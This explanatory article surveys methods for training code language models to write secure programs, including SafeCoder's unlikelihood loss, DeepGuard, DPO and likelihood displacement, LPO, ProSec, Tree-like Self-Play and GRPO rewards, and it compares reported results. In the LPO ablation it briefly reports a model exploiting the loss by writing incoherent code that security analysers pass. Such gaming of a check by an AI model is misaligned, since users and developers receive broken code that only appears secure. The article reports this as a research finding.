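Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) invented this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next word, 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalised words that had already appeared. Another version penalised repetition in text the model had just written, an early use of on-policy examples. SafeCoder applies the loss only to programs collected in advance.

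The masks come from a token-by-token comparison of the two programs. In the RSA pair, the comparison marks only the key lengths, 2048 in one version and 1024 in the other. When He and colleagues trained on all the tokens instead of only the marked ones, the secure share fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2.

A strict comparison of tokens has the problem that SVEN's mixed masks were meant to solve. If a fix only adds code, as in the web-page function, the comparison marks no tokens in the insecure version, so the unlikelihood loss has nothing to act on. The model then learns about that flaw only from the secure version.

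SafeCoder protects the model's other abilities by mixing ordinary training data with the security data. Each step draws a random example from the combined set. Training uses L_sec and L_vul for a secure-insecure pair, and the standard loss for an ordinary request with a good answer. The ordinary data consisted of 33,000 programming tasks for the coding models and 18,000 conversations for the general-purpose ones. It was 5 to 12 times as large as the security data, and He and colleagues found no need to balance the two.

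### What the unlikelihood loss does to a single token

Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities only indirectly, by changing the weights that produce the logits. The gradient of the loss shows in which direction and how strongly each logit should move.

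Suppose the insecure key size is now the most likely completion in the RSA function. After `bits=`, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 1024, 0.3 to 2048 and 0.1 to 512, which is even weaker than 1024. The insecure program in the pair uses 1024, so the loss is −log(1 − p) with p = 0.6.

The mathematical appendix of *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient with the chain rule. The loss changes with p at the rate 1 / (1 − p). The probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), and with the logit of another token j at the rate −p × pⱼ. Multiplying these gives:

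- for the unwanted token, a downward push of p, which is 0.6 here
- for every other token j, an upward push of pⱼ × p / (1 − p)

Since p / (1 − p) is 1.5, the push on 2048 is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and the push on 512 is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The two upward pushes add up to 0.6, so they balance the downward one.

The table shows what happens if each logit moves by the full amount of its push, first with each loss alone and then with both together. A real training step is much smaller and changes weights that all the tokens share.

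| Key length | Probability before | Unlikelihood loss on 1024 | Ordinary loss on 2048 | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 (insecure) | 60% | −0.60, to 35.9% | −0.60, to 32.2% | −1.20, to 14.7% |
| 2048 (secure) | 30% | +0.45, to 51.4% | +0.70, to 59.0% | +1.15, to 76.8% |
| 512 (insecure) | 10% | +0.15, to 12.7% | −0.10, to 8.8% | +0.05, to 8.5% |

The unlikelihood loss on its own makes 1024 less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. The lost probability is spread over the other tokens, and those that were already likely get the most. In this example, most of it goes to 2048, though 512 also becomes more likely. If the model had started with 0.3 for 512 and 0.1 for 2048, the same step would have raised 512 to 51.4%. The chance of an insecure key would have fallen only from 90% to 87.3%, and most of the remaining insecure keys would have been 512-bit, which are weaker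 than 1024-bit keys.

SafeCoder avoids this by combining the two losses. L_sec raises the probability of 2048, the right answer, and both losses lower the probability of 1024. Some of the advantage in the last column comes from the larger step produced by adding the two losses' gradients.

With both losses, the logit for 512 still rises slightly, and its probability falls only because the logit for 2048 rises much more. Welleck and colleagues showed that this happens whenever the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5 and the two losses have equal weight. Below 0.5 the effect reverses. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) notes that the combined loss then moves probability from all the tokens that neither program uses to the preferred one. In the RSA case, that would reduce the probability of 512, but also that of a secure choice such as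 4096.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) raises a related objection. Normally, the gradient on the correct token shrinks as the model learns that token, and training stabilizes. But while the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5, the gradient on the correct token grows as that token becomes more likely. This probably matters little for SafeCoder, because both losses also lower the unwanted token's probability, which should soon fall below 0.5.

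The push against the unwanted token also weakens as training succeeds. It is 0.6 when the token's probability is 0.6, but 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. The loss therefore works well on a token the model strongly favours, but is slow to remove the last of its probability. A developer could try to avoid this by reversing the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training minimises log p. The downward push would then be 1 − p, which is 0.95 when the probability is 0.05 and keeps growing as the token becomes rarer. That loss has no lower limit, so training would keep pushing against a token that was already very unlikely and could do a lot of damage to the model's other predictions.

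The unlikelihood loss's upward pushes on the other tokens always add up to p, so their total can never exceed 1. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* warns that this loss can be unstable too, because the factor p / (1 − p) in those pushes grows without limit as p approaches 1. But the other tokens' probabilities shrink at the same time, which offsets that growth.

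### SafeCoder's results

He et al. tested six models on 60 short tasks, generating 100 programs per task and using CodeQL to check whether they were secure. The first three models in the table are built for code and the others are general-purpose. "Ordinary tuning" is instruction tuning without the security data. The last two columns show the share of HumanEval problems each model solved on the first attempt.

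| Model | Secure share, untuned | Ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
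| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

With SafeCoder, all six models scored about 90% on security, 21 to 30 points higher than with ordinary tuning. Ordinary tuning had already improved security a little, so comparing SafeCoder with the untuned models would overstate its effect. HumanEval scores fell for every model, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, four of the six models scored within 0.1 points of their results with ordinary tuning, while Phi-2 did better and CodeLlama did worse.

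The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On a JavaScript task involving path traversal, StarCoder-1B wrote no secure programs before or after ordinary tuning, but all its programs were secure with SafeCoder. On two Python tasks that load data from an untrusted file, ordinary tuning alone raised the share of secure programs from about 30% to 100%. But on a task about a web link that opens in a new tab, ordinary tuning reduced that share from 98.9% to 14.1%, while with SafeCoder it was 100%.

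He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with an adapted version of SVEN on the same data. The adapted SVEN traded security against working code at every weight they tried for its KL term, while SafeCoder did well on both. Unlike the published SVEN, this version had no prefixes or contrastive loss. It fine-tuned the whole model with SafeCoder's own L_sec and L_vul and added the KL term. The comparison therefore mainly concerns how to preserve the model's other abilities, and it favours mixing in ordinary data over using a KL term to keep predictions on unchanged tokens close to the original model's. The adapted SVEN also started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, unlike SafeCoder.

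Results from Wang and colleagues are independent evidence that SafeCoder's losses separate secure from insecure code better than ordinary fine-tuning does. When they produced their two weight changes with SafeCoder-style training, the cosine similarity of the changes fell to 0.16–0.58. The changes still overlapped, probably in part because the ordinary programming data pulls both in the same direction.

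### DeepGuard and the model's inner layers

SVEN and SafeCoder both train on the model's final output, the probabilities of the next token. A language model computes these in a stack of layers, each revising the vectors from the layer below. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DeepGuard* that information about security is easier to find partway up the stack, because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

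To check this, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each layer to recognise vulnerable code. In four of the five models they tested, its confidence peaked before the last layer and then declined. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it fell from 0.89 at its peak to 0.33 at the last layer. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it did not decline.

DeepGuard adds a small network, the analyser, which combines the vectors from the top four layers and gives every token a security score between 0 and 1. The score of a program is the average over its tokens. Training uses SVEN's 803 pairs and three losses:

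1. A contrastive loss, max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul)), where s_sec and s_vul are the scores of the two programs in a pair. It is zero once the secure program scores higher by at least the margin Δ.
2. The ordinary loss on the secure program.
3. A KL term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

DeepGuard also adjusts the model's logits while it generates code. During training, it keeps a tally for every token in the model's vocabulary, which goes up when the token appears in a secure program and down when it appears in an insecure one. When a user makes a request, the analyser scores it, and DeepGuard adds a fraction of each token's tally to that token's logit. The fraction is larger for requests with lower scores. The adjustment is at most 1 in either direction and stays the same for the whole answer. In one example, it discouraged the token `f`, which in Python can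 start a string with a variable inserted into it. Code that builds a system command this way lets an attacker add their own commands.

Huang and colleagues tested five models on tasks that check whether each program works and is secure. The table gives the secure-and-correct rate. Constrained decoding, a method from Fu and colleagues (2024), restricts which tokens the model may choose and involves no training.

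| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 52.7% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 52.2% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 63.8% | 80.7% |

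DeepGuard beat SVEN on every model, by about 8 points on average (the paper's figure of 11.9% is a relative improvement). It scored highest on three of the five models, and constrained decoding scored highest on the two DeepSeek models. Huang and colleagues write that DeepGuard also had the highest share of secure programs among those that worked on all five models, but their results show this is false for the two DeepSeek models. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, constrained decoding reached 92.9% and DeepGuard 84.9%.

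On Seed-Coder-8B, the whole gain depended on the adjustment to the logits. When Huang and colleagues switched it off and let the trained model write normally, its secure-and-correct rate dropped from 80.7% to 61.5%, slightly below the original model's 61.8%. Training alone had therefore made no measurable difference to the security of the code. This may be because the contrastive loss, unlike an unlikelihood loss, never directly lowers the probability of an insecure token. Training can reduce this loss by making secure and insecure programs easier for the analyser to tell apart, without changing which of them the model writes.

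The adjustment also interferes with ordinary programming, where a token such as `f` is usually harmless. It lowered HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 7.5 points on the three models Huang and colleagues tested. A more responsive version could rescore the code as the model writes it, but doing so every 64 tokens made generation take 39% longer.

The evidence for using several layers is better, though incomplete. On Seed-Coder-8B, a version of DeepGuard using only the last layer reached 73.8%, compared with 80.2% for two layers and 80.7% for four. But the gains across models don't fit the explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the signal didn't fade, gained 11.5 points over the original model, about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where it faded most.

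## How does preference optimisation use secure-insecure pairs?

SafeCoder trains on the two programs in a pair with separate losses, one that makes the secure tokens more likely and one that makes the insecure tokens less likely. Preference optimisation uses a single loss that depends only on how the two programs compare. The best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested on summaries and conversations.

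### The DPO loss

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. It scores each program by how far its log-probability has moved since then:

r(y) = β × [ log P(y) − log P_ref(y) ]

P(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole program y for a given request, P_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and β is a fixed number. Every program scores zero at the start of training. A positive score means training has made the program more likely.

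DPO then turns the scores of the secure and the insecure program into the probability that the secure one would win a comparison. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to predict the winner of a contest from two ratings:

P(secure wins) = σ( r(y_sec) − r(y_ins) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

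L_DPO = −log σ( r(y_sec) − r(y_ins) )

The scoring rule may look arbitrary, but it follows from an older method. Developers used to train a separate reward model to rate answers, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward r, the best possible solution to that problem is

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

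where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log [ P(y) / P_ref(y) ] + β log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a request, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore train the model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the secure program up and that of the insecure program down, with a strength of β × σ( r(y_ins) − r(y_sec) ). With β at 1, the strength is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once r(y_sec) exceeds r(y_ins) by 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

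### Both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't distinguish between the secure program becoming more likely and its likelihood merely falling less than the insecure program's. In the RSA example, suppose that the model chooses only the key length, that 2048 is preferred to 1024 in the pair, and that β is 1.

| Key length | Before training | Result A | Result B |
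|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (secure) | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| 1024 (insecure) | 60% | 9% | 2% |
| 512 (insecure) | 10% | 1% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In result A, the probability of 2048 has tripled and that of 1024 has fallen to 0.15 times its old value, so the ratio between the two changes is 20. In result B, the probability of 2048 has fallen to two thirds of its old value and that of 1024 to one thirtieth, so the ratio is also 20. Both models therefore have the same DPO loss. But model A writes an insecure key 10% of the time, while model B does so 80% of the time, which is more often than before training.

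Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Their prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This did little harm, because much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

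A DPO step can fail to raise the probability of 2048 because all tokens share weights. If each logit could move independently, the step would raise 2048, lower 1024 and leave 512 alone, so the probability of 2048 would always rise. In a real model, a token's logit depends on how well its vector matches a vector for the text so far. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two token vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and what remains may match some third token better than the preferred one, in which case the third token gains the most.

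Razin and colleagues show that longer answers behave in the same way when the model represents them similarly. This is worrying for secure-insecure pairs, which are usually almost the same program. The experiments used ordinary text, though, and similarity in the model's internal vectors predicted the effect much better than overlap in wording. A pair that shares 91% of its tokens is therefore a likely but not certain candidate for displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers also fell on test data.

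*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for code models. The researchers trained three small models on pairs of programs that differed in correctness or speed, and measured the probabilities of 500 preferred and rejected programs every 100 steps. DPO lowered the probabilities of both, but lowered those of the rejected programs more. The preferred programs became less likely even when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on them. The lost probability tends to go to whichever answer was already most likely under the model, which could be a better program or an insecure one that appears in none of the pairs.

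Yin and colleagues didn't track these probabilities for security pairs, but they tested how secure the trained models' code was. They made 3,145 pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into solutions to programming-contest problems, then trained six models. DPO raised the share of secure programs by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, while supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs alone raised it by 12.8 to 16.6. Running DPO after fine-tuning changed the result by between −0.6 and +0.9 points. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have little to do with security, because contest problems rarely involve it and a model that imitates contest solutions may just write plainer programs.

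### What whole-program pairs leave unclear

One remedy is to concentrate the loss on the tokens that determine whether a program is secure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, which introduced the DiSCo data set, argues that when there are only a few such tokens, spreading the loss over the whole program weakens their signal.

The log-probability of a program is a sum over its tokens. If a secure and an insecure program begin identically, their terms are the same up to the first difference, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. The tokens after the difference cause a problem because, even when they are the same in both programs, the model predicts them from different preceding text, so their probabilities can move separately.

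Suppose that 50 more tokens follow the key length in the RSA function. If each becomes about 6% less likely after `bits=1024` and nothing else changes, the log-probability of the insecure program falls by about 3. That gap is as large as the one in the table above, and the loss falls just as far. But the model generates 1024 exactly as often as before. Only the tokens after it have become less likely, which has no benefit and may lead to broken code.

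### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* proposes Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which applies the comparison only to the tokens that differ. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token in the two programs, and requires the secure one to win by at least a margin γ. LPO adds a loss mask m that marks the differing tokens, as SafeCoder's does:

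Δ = (β / n_sec) × Σ mₜ log P(secure token t) − (β / n_ins) × Σ mₜ log P(insecure token t)

L_LPO = −log σ( Δ − γ ) − α × Σ (1 − mₜ) log P(secure token t)

Here n_sec and n_ins are the numbers of tokens in the secure and insecure programs. The second part of the loss is the ordinary supervised loss on the tokens of the secure program that the mask leaves out, weighted by α = 0.05. It is meant to keep the model writing coherent programs. It doesn't protect the masked secure tokens from likelihood displacement, because it skips them. As with SafeCoder, when a fix only adds code, there are no tokens to mark in the insecure program.

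The model is first trained by supervised fine-tuning on DiSCo's secure programs, each preceded by an explanation of the likely weakness and its fix. LPO then trains it on the secure-insecure pairs. Both programs in a pair have the same explanation, so the mask excludes it from the comparison.

The paper tests four models on four sets of security tasks in Python. It counts a program as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit finds any problem in it, even one unrelated to the weakness the task was designed for. The table gives the percentage of insecure programs on SecurityEval, one of the four sets, so lower is better.

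| Model | Untrained | SafeCoder | Fine-tuning on DiSCo | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 51.7% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 49.8% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

DPO and SimPO were within two points of fine-tuning on every model, which agrees with what Yin and colleagues found for DPO after fine-tuning. LPO improved on fine-tuning by 8 to 20 points. It had the lowest percentage of insecure programs in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. The exception was Phi-2 on the tasks from the 2021 study of Copilot, where 73.9% of programs were insecure after LPO and 64.3% after fine-tuning alone.

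The paper also removes parts of the method one at a time for StarCoder2-7B:

| Version | Insecure on SecurityEval | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the mask | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the likelihood term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without the explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without fine-tuning first | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Without the mask, the security gain over fine-tuning disappears. Without the likelihood term, the security score improves further, but the model loses more than a quarter of its score on ordinary problems. The paper attributes this to the model exploiting the loss by writing incoherent code in which the analysers find nothing wrong. Surprisingly, the explanations matter mostly for working code, and the paper doesn't establish why.

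LPO reduces many kinds of flaw. StarCoder2's programs originally had problems in 32 weakness classes. SafeCoder eliminated one of them, SQL injection, while LPO eliminated eight others but not all SQL injection. LPO's effect on whether the code worked varied by model. CodeLlama's HumanEval score was slightly higher after LPO than after fine-tuning alone, but Mistral's dropped from 37.1% to 28.7%.

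### ProSec: pairs from the model itself

ProSec changes the training programs but not the loss. The model being trained writes both the insecure program and its repair, for tasks designed to provoke a particular weakness. Xu and colleagues then train it on these pairs with SimPO, without a mask. They start from models that have finished all their other training, so a developer can add ProSec last without repeating earlier stages.

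Xu and colleagues take the preferred program from a repair rather than from any answer to the same task that passed the analyser, because such an answer may have avoided the danger altogether. In their example, the task is to list the files in a directory, and the insecure program puts the user's text into a system command. Another answer passed the analyser because it ran a fixed example command and ignored the user's input. Preferring that answer would teach the model nothing about handling the input safely.

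ProSec's data also includes the pairs for ordinary tasks in which the security-minded answer loses. To pick the most useful of these extra pairs, Xu and colleagues run a trial:

1. They train the model on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and save a copy every 100 steps.
2. For each candidate, they check whether the normal answer became less likely over those copies as the secure answer to the related security task became more likely.
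3. They keep the candidates where this link is strongest, since those are the ordinary answers that security training damages most.

The model needs the extra pairs to stay good at ordinary tasks. When the researchers included only 10% of the candidates, just 5.9% of the model's programs were vulnerable, but its score on ordinary tasks fell from 42.8% to 15.3%. When they included 70%, 25.6% of its programs were vulnerable and it scored 45.1%. Judged on security alone, the 10% model would have looked better. Choosing the pairs this way also improved security. With 30% of the candidates, 27.5% of programs were vulnerable, compared with 32.8% when the pairs were chosen at random, and the ordinary scores were almost the same.

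For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained two models with SimPO, once on SafeCoder's pairs and once on ProSec's. They tested the resulting models on 694 tasks in five languages from PurpleLlama, Meta's security benchmark. "Ordinary coding" is the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt in a multilingual version of HumanEval.

| Model and data | Vulnerable programs | Ordinary coding |
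|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, before | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| with SafeCoder's data | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| with ProSec's data | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, before | 52.0% | 24.9% |
| with SafeCoder's data | 40.3% | 27.8% |
| with ProSec's data | 26.0% | 29.0% |

ProSec's data did better than SafeCoder's by 11 and 14 points. The paper's claim of 25.2% to 35.4% more security refers to the relative reduction in vulnerable programs. For CodeLlama, the advantage came from languages other than Python. The two data sets gave nearly the same result in Python (20.0% and 19.7%), but in Java, ProSec's data reduced the share of vulnerable programs to 26.9%, compared with 54.7% for SafeCoder's.

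These results probably overstate ProSec's performance somewhat. Xu and colleagues labelled its pairs with an analyser that earlier work had used with the same benchmark, so training and testing are likely to use the same criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. SafeCoder's pairs come from GitHub commits, which He and colleagues filtered with a different analyser, CodeQL.

The choice of loss also matters. In a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, ProSec's data reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 40.8% to 25.4% with SimPO, but only to 34.7% with DPO. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings carefully only for SimPO, so tuning may explain part of the difference. Still, together with the results from Yin and colleagues, the difference suggests that plain DPO is a poor default for this kind of data.

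A developer could also skip the training, run the analyser on everything the model writes, and ask the model for repairs. With up to five rounds of repair, Phi-3-mini got down to 26.3%, about the same as ProSec achieved without any. With up to ten rounds it reached 19.4%, so repair works better than the training if the user is willing to wait.

### Tree-like Self-Play

ProSec's pairs can differ in many places, and LPO finds the important tokens by comparing two finished programs. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a single secure program and look for where it could have become insecure. They call the method Tree-like Self-Play (TSP) because the program could have branched at any token.

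It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a secure program and marks the lines where a less careful programmer could have introduced a weakness. If several lines could lead to the same weakness, it marks only the most important one.
2. A frozen copy of the model in training receives the program up to a marked point and writes its own continuation.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the original program to the one with the new continuation, using the frozen copy as the reference.
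4. The trained model replaces the frozen copy, and the process repeats.

One example is a C function that signs a receipt using OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The secure version calls `CMS_final` and stops if the call fails. The marked point is that call, which the insecure branch also makes, but without checking whether it succeeded. The program could then continue with an incomplete signature.

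The two programs are identical up to the marked point, so the tokens before it cancel in the DPO loss and the comparison correctly starts there. But the loss also counts everything the model writes after that point, so TSP solves only half of the problem that LPO's mask addresses.

To check the marking, two security experts independently marked 15% of the 1,353 C and C++ functions in one of the data sets. The language model agreed with their verdict nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.86 against 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

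The continuations didn't get the same scrutiny. Chen and colleagues treat every one as the insecure half of a pair, but the paper describes no analyser or reviewer that confirms this. Some must be secure, since more than half of CodeLlama's answers passed the security test before training. A continuation identical to the original has no effect because the two scores are equal, but one that is secure and written differently pushes the model away from secure code. TSP therefore partly teaches the model to write like the original program, whether or not the alternative has a flaw.

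For the main test, Chen and colleagues trained on SafeCoder's data and measured the secure share on SecurityEval's 121 Python tasks with CodeQL. These are the results for CodeLlama-7B:

| Training | Secure share | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 57.0% | 34.1% |
| Self-play without marked points | 69.6% | 33.3% |
| SafeCoder | 73.7% | 33.9% |
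| Tree-like Self-Play | 75.8% | 34.0% |

TSP did far better than fine-tuning and lost almost no ordinary coding ability. The marked points seem to help, since self-play without them scored six percentage points lower. But TSP's lead over SafeCoder is only 2.1 percentage points, or two or three programs out of 121 tasks with one answer each, so it could easily be chance. The paper reports that TSP also came first on two Qwen models, which makes a real advantage more likely.

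LPO left 15.6% of CodeLlama's SecurityEval programs insecure and TSP left 24.2%, but these figures don't show that LPO beats TSP, because the two papers measured insecurity differently. Both tested the released SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B on SecurityEval, and it wrote insecure code 26.3% of the time in one paper and 51.7% in the other. The LPO paper's test is much stricter because it uses an additional analyser and counts every problem found.

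The results for C and C++ are harder to interpret. A language model judged the programs, because compiling them all would have been too difficult. For CodeLlama, Chen and colleagues report 115 vulnerabilities before training, 103 with ordinary self-play and 94 with TSP. They give the same three numbers for a separate test in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, so it is unclear which test the numbers come from.

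The effect varied by weakness class. Compared with ordinary self-play, TSP reduced unchecked return values (CWE-252) from 12 to 0 and cross-site scripting from 36 to 16. But use after free (CWE-416), in which a program uses memory it has already released, rose from 3 to 7, and null pointer dereferences (CWE-690) rose from 7 to 14. Chen and colleagues point out that in the classes that improved, the mistake and its consequence are in the same place. A program that uses released memory may have released it dozens of lines earlier, and every step in between can look reasonable, so marking one line is of limited use.

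### Collected mistakes and the model's own

SVEN, SafeCoder and DiSCo all use insecure programs that somebody else wrote, while ProSec and TSP use on-policy examples, which are written by the model being trained. The main argument for on-policy examples follows from the DPO loss. Suppose the model has a one in a million chance of generating a collected insecure program. Training can reduce that to one in a hundred million, which widens the log-probability gap between the secure and insecure programs by 4.6 and lowers the loss considerably. Users won't notice the change, because the model would almost never have written that program anyway. The model is at least fairly likely to repeat a program it wrote itself, so making that program less likely has more effect on the code users receive.

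Likelihood displacement is another reason to use on-policy insecure examples. Training on a collected pair can lower the probability of both programs. If that probability moves to the answer the model already favours, and that answer has the same weakness, the weakness can become more common. An on-policy insecure example is often close to the favoured answer, so training on it directly discourages that answer. This protection is incomplete, because Razin and colleagues' analysis of displacement also covers on-policy pairs.

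Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs in which both answers come from the reference model. For pairs from elsewhere, they suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the data. LPO roughly follows this approach in its two stages.

Collected examples can include mistakes that the model makes only once in a thousand attempts, which sampling would probably miss, and flaws that people recognised but no analyser detects. On-policy examples are limited to what the model writes when sampled and, in ProSec's case, to what the analyser detects.

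On-policy examples also become less useful as training succeeds. If a model makes a mistake in 40% of its attempts, 100 attempts yield about 40 negative examples. Once the rate falls to 2%, they yield about two, and those are likely to involve less obvious versions of the mistake. ProSec avoids this shortage by collecting all its pairs before training, but these show the original model's mistakes and gradually go out of date. Xu and colleagues list the fixed data set as a limitation and suggest reinforcement learning as a next step. TSP writes new continuations in every round, so they stay up to date, but it labels them all insecure even as more of them become secure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own negative examples become less challenging as it improves, which may prevent it from discovering deeper flaws.

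The experiments don't show which source of insecure programs is better. With equal amounts of data, ProSec's pairs beat SafeCoder's by about four points, but the tasks and the analyser also differed. In Chen and colleagues' Python test, all the methods used SafeCoder's data, and self-play without marked points did worse than SafeCoder with its collected mistakes, 69.6% against 73.7%. However, SafeCoder also used a mask and a different loss. These two comparisons and the LPO results suggest that directing training at the right tokens matters at least as much as where the insecure program came from.

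## How can reinforcement learning penalise vulnerable code?

ProSec's negative examples go out of date as the model improves, whereas reinforcement learning collects new ones throughout training. The model keeps writing programs, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. The insecure programs that training penalises are therefore always on-policy, and nobody has to supply secure versions of them.

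Developers still use collections of insecure programs, either to choose tasks on which the model is likely to make a mistake or to train the judge that assigns the rewards. The model no longer trains on these programs directly, but labels matter as much as before. Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, write that reinforcement learning "reshapes rather than eliminates the labeling problem".

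### Comparing attempts at the same task

Several of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, for example eight.
2. Each program i receives a reward rᵢ.
3. The reward becomes an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the program did than the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
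4. Training raises the log-probability of every token in a program if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If all eight programs earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, doesn't need groups. It trains a second network to predict the reward, and the advantage depends on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. Both methods clip updates to limit how much one step can change a token's probability.

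For a program with a negative advantage, step 4 amounts to reversing the sign of the ordinary supervised loss, which is risky on a fixed set of insecure programs. The risk is smaller in reinforcement learning because training penalises only tokens the model has written. A token with probability p appears in a fraction p of the attempts, and each appearance produces a push of 1 − p times the size of the advantage. With an advantage of −1, the average push is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.05 when p is 0.05. The average push shrinks as the mistake becomes rare, much as it does with the unlikelihood loss.

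### When training reinforces an insecure program

The advantage depends on the other programs in the group, so the same insecure program can be encouraged in one group and discouraged in another. In SecureVibe, which Wang and colleagues designed for coding agents, a solution earns 1 if it passes both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it works but is insecure, and −0.5 if it fails the functional tests, even if it passes the security tests. A change that can't be applied to the project earns −0.75, and submitting nothing earns −1. A working but insecure solution is therefore encouraged when the others in its group fail the functional tests, and discouraged when they pass both sets of tests.

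The table shows the advantages in three possible groups of eight:

| Group | Mean reward | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 secure, 4 insecure, 2 failing | 0.375 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| 6 secure, 2 insecure | 0.875 | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| 6 insecure, 2 failing | 0.25 | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In the first group, the two failures pull the mean below 0.5, so training reinforces the insecure programs, though less than the secure ones. In the second, the insecure programs are the worst in the group, and training strongly discourages them. In the third, they are the best in the group. SecureVibe discards groups in which no attempt has a positive reward, but it keeps this one because 0.5 is positive.

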